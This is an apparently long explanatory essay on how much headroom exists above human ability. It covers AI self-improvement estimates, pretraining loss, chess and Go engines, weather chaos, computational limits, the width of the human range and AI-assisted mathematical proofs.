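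Naam relies mainly on OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. They could do tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% reliability, while benchmark scores suggested about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naam grants that the two kinds of task differ, but doubts this explains a 16-fold gap. In a later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reported that the figure from OpenAI's research grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had predicted.

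METR found another sign of a weak loop. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up a small language model's training run, which volunteers had already cut from 45 minutes to under two. The best two models made the run about 1% and 1.5% faster, according to The Decoder. Human improvements had taken about $2,500 worth of working time for each 1%. The tested models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are no longer the best available.

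A METR investigation inside Anthropic, summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests otherwise. It concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. In the simple model, a doubling due entirely to AI would mean a $\lambda$ of 0.5, which is well above Naam's estimate but still too low for the loop to sustain itself.

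The acceleration may also just reflect Anthropic getting the same one-off boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025.

Ord shows that even correctly measured returns over a limited period can't reveal whether a process will eventually explode, because the loop can strengthen or weaken later. The time each round takes also matters. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, training a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips can take decades. Partly for this reason, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat improvements in software, chip design and chip production as separate loops in *three types of intelligence explosion*.

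Naam's argument is about speed, so it gives little support to the near-ceiling claim. Even if the self-improvement loop is weak, people and growing computing power could still improve AI far past human level, only more slowly. Noah Smith, who published the post and is agnostic about its argument, expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" whether or not there is an intelligence explosion.

### The fall in pretraining loss

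*Pretraining* is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, and $n$ is the number of tokens. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported its models' losses on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token, so a modest change in loss accompanied a very large change in ability.

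*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This acceleration is hard to reconcile with the idea that neural networks were already close to their ceiling.

Part of the change could come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Ord worries the shape of the graph is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. Some early models may also have split text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the acceleration. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automated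 research. The acceleration therefore isn't strong evidence against Naam's view.

Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家 gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

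| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart in capability. Loss was nearly flat between 2023 and 2025, even though the models improved a great deal.

Loss does have a limit of its own, because nobody can predict every token. It is the sum of the randomness in the text, $H$, and the model's own shortfall, $D$:

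$$L = H + D$$

OpenAI doesn't know the value of $H$ for its code. If it is 0.3, the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 closed a quarter of the gap to $H$. If it is 0.7, the same fall closed almost three-quarters of the gap, and little is left to gain on this measure. OpenAI expects loss to fall more slowly as it approaches $H$, but expects each small reduction there to bring a larger increase in intelligence.

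## Limits set by the task: games, forecasts and computation

Performance on many tasks, like a language model's loss, has a limit that no chip or training method can change. How far people are from that limit varies greatly by task.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give two reasons why headroom can be small. A task may be so easy that people do it almost perfectly, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly.

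### Solved games

In noughts and crosses, checkers and chess, players take turns, see the whole board and use no dice. Every position therefore has a fixed result under perfect play, which a computer can in principle find by working backwards from the end. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. It is a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a winning position, and otherwise it is a draw. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, and the game is a draw under perfect play.

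Checkers has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible positions. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta announced that it had solved the game, 18 years after starting. The team worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start until every line of play needed for the proof reached a known result. Checkers is a draw when both sides play perfectly, and a program that follows the proof never loses.

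The best human player was already close to that standard. Marion Tinsley lost only seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995. Two of those losses came in his 1992 match against Schaeffer's program Chinook, in which he also won four games and drew 33. Even other masters, though, had far more room to improve.

### Chess near perfect play

Chess has around $10^{44}$ possible positions, far too many to solve in the same way. Programmers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces, and in one of them the winner needs 549 moves to force checkmate. No grandmaster could find those moves unaided, so perfect play is well beyond human ability even with only seven pieces on the board.

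Nobody has proved the result of perfect play from the starting position in chess, but most experts expect a draw. The best chess programs, called engines, draw almost every game against each other from the normal start, so the organisers of engine championships make them begin from openings that favour one side. Nearly every game in recent finals of the correspondence world championship, where players may use engines and spend days on a move, has also ended in a draw.

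The chess engine Stockfish had a rating of about 3,650 in 2025 on CCRL, a rating list for engines. Magnus Carlsen's rating against other people was about 2,840. If the two scales matched, Carlsen could expect to score about 1% of the points against Stockfish. They may not match exactly, because the engines on the list play only each other.

Draws make it hard for ratings to rise much further. Suppose a new engine never loses to a near-perfect opponent and wins a share $w$ of their games. Its expected score is $(1+w)/2$, so by the Elo formula its lead is

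$$400 \log_{10}\frac{1+w}{1-w}$$

| Share of games won, with the rest drawn | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3 |
| 10% | 35 |
| 30% | 108 |
| 50% | 191 |

A perfect player that beat Stockfish in 10% of games and drew the rest would therefore be rated only about 3,685. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, who studied how players' errors shrink as their ratings rise, estimated that error-free play would be rated roughly 3,600. Engines have since passed that figure, so it was either too low or on a slightly different scale. By either estimate, engines appear to be near the ceiling when they play strong opponents from the normal starting position.

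### What a lead is worth in pieces

Chess engines win practically every even game against people, so the results don't show how large their lead is. Odds games, in which the stronger side starts without some of its pieces, measure it better. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, have trained versions of it for odds games.

Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's highest-rated players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a slower event with prize money and anti-cheating supervision, and fast online games against grandmasters in the world's top 50.

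| Leela starts without | Time for each player | Opponents | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Lenderman | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Nakamura | Won by 14 points to 2 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2,714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
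| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen | Bullet (about a minute) | Nakamura | Match drawn |

More thinking time helps the human players a great deal. With an extra rook, the top grandmasters scored 25% in three-minute games. The Jerusalem players had ratings almost 550 points lower but scored 29% with 90 minutes each, while Leela still moved at blitz speed. Nobody won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97% on the scale used by the chess site Lichess.

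In another challenge, Leela gave up its queen in return for only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus a second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, who has a blitz rating above 2,700, finished ahead, by 20 points to 14. Wins against Leela took more than 70 moves on average, which is a lot to play in three minutes. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which covers casual online games at many handicaps, warns that its figures probably make Leela look stronger than it is, but the volunteers in this challenge were strong players trying to win a prize.

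The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games against its engine, a player rated about 2,600 would break even with an extra knight, and one rated about 2,400 with an extra rook. If engine and human ratings were comparable, a lead of roughly 1,000 points would be worth about a knight.

A perfect opponent would never lose with an extra rook. In theory, every move in a lost position is equally bad, so a perfect player that cared only about the theoretical result might lose quickly. Leela Chess Zero wins odds games, which it starts with fewer pieces than its opponent, by making positions so complicated that people make mistakes. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observed that keeping up the tension matters much more in odds chess than playing the best moves. So beating people is a different skill from playing perfectly, and it has a different ceiling. The Leela team expects its odds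 versions to keep improving much faster than is possible in standard chess.

### Go handicaps

In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones as a handicap. Before strong programs existed, professionals often guessed that they would need about three stones to play evenly with a perfect player. In January 2018 the program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top player, and won in 77 moves. In December 2019 the program HanDol played two games against Lee Sedol at the same handicap, and each side won one. The best players were therefore about two stones behind the programs of that time.

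Go had headroom above its best programs as well as above people, because those programs had weaknesses that a near-perfect player would not. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo, one of the strongest programs. Pelrine played without a computer's help, using a trick that researchers had found by training another program to look for weaknesses. The trick is to slowly surround a group of KataGo's stones, because the program fails to detect that the group is in danger.

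### Why weather forecasts run out

A system is *chaotic* if small errors in our knowledge of its state grow exponentially. If an error doubles every $d$ days, it grows from an initial size $e$ to a size $E$ that ruins the forecast after

$$T = d \log_2\frac{E}{e}$$

If forecast errors double every 1.5 days, measurements ten times as precise add five days of useful forecasts, and another tenfold improvement adds five more. Forecast range would then have no ceiling, but extending it would require exponentially greater precision, much as the rocket equation requires exponentially more fuel for higher speeds.

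The atmosphere may have a stricter limit, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Suppose an error at the largest scale takes five days to spoil the forecast, and the same process takes 63% as long each time the scale halves, a figure that comes from the theory of turbulence. The total time for an error to grow from an arbitrarily small scale is then

$$5 \times (1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) = \frac{5}{1 - 0.63} \approx 13.5 \text{ days}$$

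More precise measurements would extend forecasts by less and less, and no forecast could reach beyond 13.5 days. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, and Edward Lorenz described it in 1969. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual two-week estimate to a 1966 report that found errors doubling every five days in an early computer model. Modern simulations give roughly the same limit. *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) puts the current practical limit at about ten days and finds that data ten times as accurate would extend it by up to five days.

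The limit applies to a single forecast of the weather on a particular day. Averages over many forecasts can stay useful for about 23 days, and anyone can predict that London will be warmer next July than next January.

### What AI weather models have changed

AI weather models learn from about forty years of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. They beat the best physics-based models on many common measures and need far less computing power. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that one such model gave useful forecasts for 9.1 days, so the improvement hasn't removed the practical limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast.

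Vonich and Hakim's result looks like a much bigger departure from earlier findings. They took GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, and adjusted its starting data until its forecast matched the weather that followed. Across 732 start times in 2020, these adjustments cut the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because finding the right starting data required knowing the weather that followed. The adjustments to the starting data also partly corrected GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted data into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

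A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), left the starting data alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. This improved forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting data had, so a good fit to past weather doesn't show whether the starting data or the model was wrong. Vonich and Hakim then accepted changes to the starting data only if they improved both models' forecasts, and put the remaining corrections into GraphCast. The gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64% to 10%. This method may give better estimates of the atmosphere's true state, but it still uses later weather to choose them.

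Vonich and Hakim suggest that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns may be predictable for at least 30 days, with small-scale errors affecting them only weakly. A more modest explanation is that small changes at the start of a chaotic model can lead to very different outcomes, so someone who knows the desired outcome can search for a change that produces it. Finding such a change shows that the model can follow the real weather, but not that a forecaster could have known which path the weather would take.

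AI weather models are also a poor test of the two-week limit, because most of them lack the rapid early growth of small errors that is supposed to cause it. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) ran four AI models designed to produce many possible forecasts from the same starting point. The models reproduced this growth poorly, although the study covered only one starting date.

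Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out small, fast movements of air. They tested four versions of Pangu-Weather with time steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. With one-hour steps, small errors grew much more realistically, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The 24-hour version forecasts better partly because it learns the average effect of small movements without tracking each one.

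### Pinball, and steering without prediction

The argument from chaos can apply to much more than weather. In Heninger (2023), *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, the example is a ball bouncing between three round disks. If each disk has a radius of 2 cm and the gaps between them are 5 cm, any error in the ball's position grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An error the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, becomes

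$$5^{12} \times 10^{-10} \approx 0.024 \text{ metres}$$

after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from fixing the starting position much more precisely, and a superintelligence would face the same limit.

The argument about prediction is sound, but Heninger also concludes that chaos puts a ceiling on how well anyone can act. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that the calculation doesn't show a ceiling on playing skill. Heninger's own account of professional players supports the objection. They avoid most of the chaos by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at ramps where its path is predictable.

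Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued that steering a system doesn't require predicting it far ahead. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict which way it will lean in a minute, but can keep it upright by watching it and making small corrections, as long as the corrections come faster than the errors grow. Sensitivity to small changes can even help, because a well-timed nudge has a large effect.

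Chaos also limits an agent's ability to steer a system. One commenter pointed out that an agent that loses contact with a chaotic system soon loses control of it, and that others who react quickly can cancel its nudges. Chaos therefore restricts a plan that must run for months without adjustment much more than one that can be adjusted along the way.

Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. Chaos may well prevent anyone from predicting a person's exact thoughts a week ahead. But salespeople and con artists succeed without such predictions, so chaos offers little protection against ordinary persuasion.

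### Forecasting human events

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting elections, which amounts to claiming that the task has a low ceiling. Researchers usually score such forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

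In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared language models with superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. GPT-4.5 is now far behind the best models, so its score is weak evidence of what models can do today.

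Drawing level wouldn't settle how much headroom is left. If an event has a probability $p$ given all the available information and a forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first part sets the ceiling on accuracy, since no forecaster with the same information can reduce it. If it averages 0.07 over the institute's questions, superforecasters are typically about 10 percentage points from the best possible forecast, and little room for improvement remains. If it averages 0.03, they are about 23 points away.

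Nobody knows the true figure. Even if it leaves little room for improvement, the ceiling applies only to forecasters with the same information. Someone who commissioned a better poll could exceed it, and so could someone able to influence the event.

### Problems that no program can solve

Some limits on computation are absolute. One is the *halting problem*, which already stood in the way of calculating a Legg–Hutter score. Turing's 1936 proof that no program can always tell whether another will stop has four steps:

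1. Suppose a program H always gives the right answer.
2. Write a program D that reads another program's code and asks H whether that program would stop if given its own code.
3. If H answers "yes", D runs forever. If H answers "no", D stops.
4. Give D its own code. Whatever H answers about D, D does the opposite, so H is wrong.

No increase in intelligence can produce a method that determines, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because such a method has been proved impossible. The proof doesn't rule out methods that work for some programs. In 2024 a group of online volunteers determined which machines stop among all those of a simple type with five internal states. The longest-running one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. Programmers can also write software in restricted ways that guarantee it will stop.

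### Problems that take too long

Other problems are solvable in principle but may take far too long. In *3-SAT*, the solver gets a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" and must choose true or false for each variable so that every condition holds. A proposed answer is quick to check but may be very hard to find. The *P versus NP* question is whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. "Quick" here means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

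The best method with a proven guarantee takes about $1.307^n$ steps for $n$ variables in the worst case. That is about 400 billion steps for 100 variables and more than $10^{23}$ for 200. A computer a million times as fast could handle only about 52 more variables in the same time. The latest improvement, in 2026, lowered the 1.307 by less than 0.00001.

Progress this slow suggests that the limit is real. If the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is true, it is real in the sense that every method for 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with $n$ in the worst case. Computer scientists have used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. However, Genewein and colleagues cite two candidate refutations from 2026, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic's Claude. If either is right, the plateau near 1.307 was due to the known methods rather than the problem itself.

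P versus NP remains open, and refuting the hypothesis wouldn't settle it. A method that took $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps would refute the hypothesis, but on large enough problems it would still take more steps than any fixed power of $n$. With 10,000 variables, it would need about $10^{30}$ steps.

Such limits are difficult to prove because a proof has to cover methods that nobody has thought of yet. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) concluded that a published claim to have proved that P and NP are different fell far short because it made an unjustified assumption about all possible methods. Experts can also be wrong about where a limit lies. Quanta Magazine's *The Year in Computer Science* (2025) describes how Andrew Krapivin, then an undergraduate, invented a way of storing data that beat a limit researchers had believed in for 40 years.

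### Hard problems with good answers

A problem can be very hard in the worst case but manageable in practice. Programs routinely solve problems like 3-SAT with millions of variables when the problems come from checking chip designs, because these have structure the programs can exploit.

An almost perfect answer may also be good enough. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and no known method solves every large case quickly. But researchers have found a route through 1.9 million places around the world and proved that it is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest one. A superintelligence might find a better route, but it could shorten the trip by at most 1 km in every 2,000.

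Some problems are hard even to approximate. In a version of 3-SAT where every condition contains three different variables, choosing true or false at random for each variable satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. In 2001 Johan Håstad published a proof that, if P and NP are different, no quick method can guarantee noticeably better results than random choice, even when all the conditions can be satisfied at once. In practice, much better answers are often possible.

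These limits apply equally to people and machines, but they don't mean that human performance is near the best possible. An ordinary computer can search $10^{11}$ combinations in minutes or hours, which people can't do in their heads.

### Estimating headroom on a new task

Planning a day's deliveries is a useful example because it has a natural measure, the distance driven. The figures below are invented.

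1. **Fix the task.** Say what counts as a good result, what information the planner has, and how much time and computing power it may use. A planner who may move the warehouse has a different task with a different ceiling.
2. **Calculate a limit if possible.** Suppose mathematics shows that no plan can be shorter than 1,000 km, and experienced planners average 1,080 km. Better planning can then save at most 80 km, or 7.4% of the distance.
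3. **See how much of the gap machines have closed.** If software averages 1,010 km, it has already saved 70 of those 80 km. The true minimum may be above 1,000 km, so there may be even less left to gain.
4. **Without a calculated limit, add resources.** Give the best system ten times the computing power, and try systems with different designs. If any of them improves a lot, the earlier results were below the ceiling. If they all level off together, the task may be the limit, unless they share the same training data or the same blind spot, as Go programs might.
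5. **If scores bunch up near the top, try a harder version.** Chess handicaps reveal leads that a list of wins can't. A delivery firm could give the software fewer vans and see when it does only as well as the human planner.
6. **Work out what the remaining gain is worth.** A 1% saving may be worthless to a firm with two vans and worth millions to one with 50,000. Ten more Elo points make no difference to a person who already loses every game.
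7. **Ask whether someone can change the task.** Live traffic data, or customers willing to accept deliveries at night, could save more than any improvement in planning.

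## How far machines have passed people, and whether people can follow

In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky drew intelligence as a horizontal line with a mouse at the left, then a chimpanzee, then a village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point, with a long empty stretch to their right. He argued that the difference between a dull person and a genius looks large only to people, because all human brains have nearly the same design. If so, an improving machine would pass through the whole human range very quickly.

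### How wide the human range is

AI Impacts compared this picture with the historical record by looking up when machines reached a beginner's level at various tasks and when they matched the best people. The series includes *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and similar pages on draughts (checkers), Go, the video game StarCraft, image classification and diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that doctors diagnose from photographs.

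| Task | Starting level | Level reached | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the best human, 1994 | 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 21 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 |
| Image classification | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

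Machines therefore spent decades within the human range at most of these tasks, and Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how wide that range is. Machines crossed it much faster in image classification, but the human benchmarks for that task are weak. The untrained benchmark is the median of five people, and the trained benchmark is one person who had learned many of the categories. Hardly anyone practises this task, so a champion might do much better.

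AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that the human range is wide compared with the space below it. It does not address how much space there is above, but chess ratings give a hint. The best program's rating rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, or 43 points a year, and then to 3,558 by 2020, or 47 points a year. The 1957 rating is unreliable, but there is no sign that progress slowed as programs passed the best people. In draughts, machines reached perfect play 13 years after they caught up with people, when Schaeffer's team solved the game.

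Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) found both the argument that similar brains imply a narrow human range and the data against it convincing, and looked for a way to reconcile them. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects the argument and offers one explanation for the data. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, which natural selection removes only gradually, so people would differ in ability whether or not the brain was easy to improve. The fact that breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse doesn't mean that adding a random part would make it better. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

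The same reasoning weakens an argument for the large-gap claim. In 1957 William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. But if the best researchers simply have fewer broken parts, their lead doesn't show that a brain slightly better than theirs would produce ten times as much again.

Language models crossed much of the range of human ability faster than chess programs did. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human test results to the capability scale from Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone*. On technical and scientific benchmarks, the best models passed the average person in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the relevant field in 2025. The average person scores 0.55 on this scale, an expert 2.54 and a top performer 4.53, so experts are as far below top performers as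 they are above the average person.

The human scores are based on little data, however. The top performer's level rests on two results, one from a top player in a geography test and one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The lab also left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, because including them put the average person above the experts. It forecast that models would reach the top performer's level around October 2027, but in mathematics they reached it sooner.

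### Mathematics in 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for people under 20, with six problems worth 42 points in all. In 2024 a Google system solved four of the problems, taking two to three days. In 2025 models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores, but the only perfect scores came from five humans. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other leading models and reported full marks for all of them. The contest can no longer show how far ahead machines are, since nobody can score more than 42.

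Unsolved problems have no such cap. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* traces how quickly machines moved on to them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, the first somewhat famous problem resolved by a language model. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down. According to Genewein and colleagues, OpenAI proved that it can do so in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution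 to Navier–Stokes.

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, which he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It says where a certain function equals zero, and one consequence is a tight limit on how irregularly prime numbers can be spread:

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

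On the left, $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is a standard estimate of it. On the right, $\pi$ is the usual 3.14. The limit holds for every $x$ from 2,657 upwards. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the limit means the estimate is off by less than 1.1 million.

Alpöge and Claude worked on their proof of the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). As recently as August, Anthropic had reported that Claude couldn't resolve the hypothesis, though the attempt produced a related new result. Alpöge chose the approach after seeing two ideas work together in a simpler setting. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he wrote in the announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Few people expected a proof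 so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay problems by the end of the year.

Many of the best mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis over 167 years, so this looks like a wide margin, though nobody can express it as a ratio. Alpöge and Claude built on mathematics that people had developed during those years, and a person chose the direction. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has written a 940-page draft of a different proof without AI. He says it is far from ready, but if it eventually works, people were closer to a proof than they seemed.

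### Work that machines can't yet do alone

The models of 2026 are much less impressive at doing research without help. Naam estimates that OpenAI's models could reliably do only about 15 minutes' worth of a researcher's work on their own. That figure is an average for January to July, but July's results were similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, under human direction, the company's models can handle tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the models' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Naam points to a similar pattern at Anthropic, where AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously.

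Machines also have room to improve at ordinary programming. FrontierCode 2.0, a test that the company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes to software on whether the people who maintain it would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, July 2026) lists other human advantages, such as reliability over long tasks, learning from few examples and knowing how far to trust one's own judgement. It also lists solving genuinely novel problems, but that claim is harder to defend after the Riemann proof.

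A simple calculation suggests how a machine can prove the Riemann hypothesis and still need help with an afternoon's research. Suppose a four-hour job consists of 16 short steps, each with the 86% success rate that OpenAI's models had on tasks of under 15 minutes, and a single unnoticed mistake ruins it. The chance of success is

$$0.86^{16} \approx 0.09$$

or 9%. In formal mathematics, a program catches each mistake, so the machine can try again. Even if an attempt at one step works only 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts works is

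$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 0.995$$

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI. Understanding AI mentions the opposite possibility, that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. So far, machines are furthest ahead of people in fields where answers are easy to check. These include mathematics, games and parts of programming, but not much of medicine or politics.

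### Chimpanzees and culture

These results show that machines have passed people at some tasks, but not how large a general gap could become. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares approach that question by comparing people with chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar overall structure, yet people have been to the moon and chimpanzees can't light a fire. They call the difference "a clear and qualitative gap" and argue that a similar one could open between machines and people. If tripling the size of a brain made such a difference, another modest improvement might make as large a difference again.

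A common reply is that culture accounts for most of the difference. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people with brains much like ours lived by hunting and gathering. The moon landing depended on writing, mathematics and metalworking, which thousands of generations had built up. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better on social tasks such as learning a solution by watching someone else.

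Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised in human homes never learned algebra. People disagreed about the reason in a discussion started by DragonGod, a user of the forum LessWrong. One participant thought that chimpanzees could learn mathematics in principle and lacked only the lifespan, the working memory and a patient enough teacher. DragonGod doubted that anyone could teach the typical chimpanzee mathematics.

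Most plausibly, a fairly small change in the brain let our ancestors pass on knowledge faster than they lost it, and culture accounts for the rest of our advantage over chimpanzees. If so, the large effect came from crossing a threshold. Another threefold improvement would have a similar effect only if there is another threshold to cross, and the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't show whether there is. One candidate is direct copying, since engineers can copy a trained model in minutes, while a person needs years to learn what a teacher knows.

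### The least intelligence that civilisation needs

Bostrom suggests that people are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation. A commenter in DragonGod's discussion supports this by arguing that civilisation appeared almost as soon, by evolutionary standards, as anyone was clever enough to build it. People today have essentially the same mental abilities as their ancestors of 20,000 years ago, and our slightly less intelligent ancestors had millions of years to build a civilisation but never did. The commenter compares us with the first amphibian that crawled onto a beach to catch insects. It had the land to itself, but later animals became far better at living there.

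"Almost as soon" overstates the speed. People existed for well over 250,000 years before they began to farm, and Neanderthals, whose brains were at least as large as ours, never did. Farming may also have required a stable climate or a denser population, in which case people had passed the minimum intelligence needed long before they started.

Even so, if people are not far above the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, the near-ceiling claim requires that minimum to be close to the maximum. That would be an odd coincidence, since food and childbirth limited the size of the brain. The closeness would make more sense if general intelligence were something a species either has or lacks, with nothing further to gain beyond speed and memory.

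### Whether any idea is beyond people

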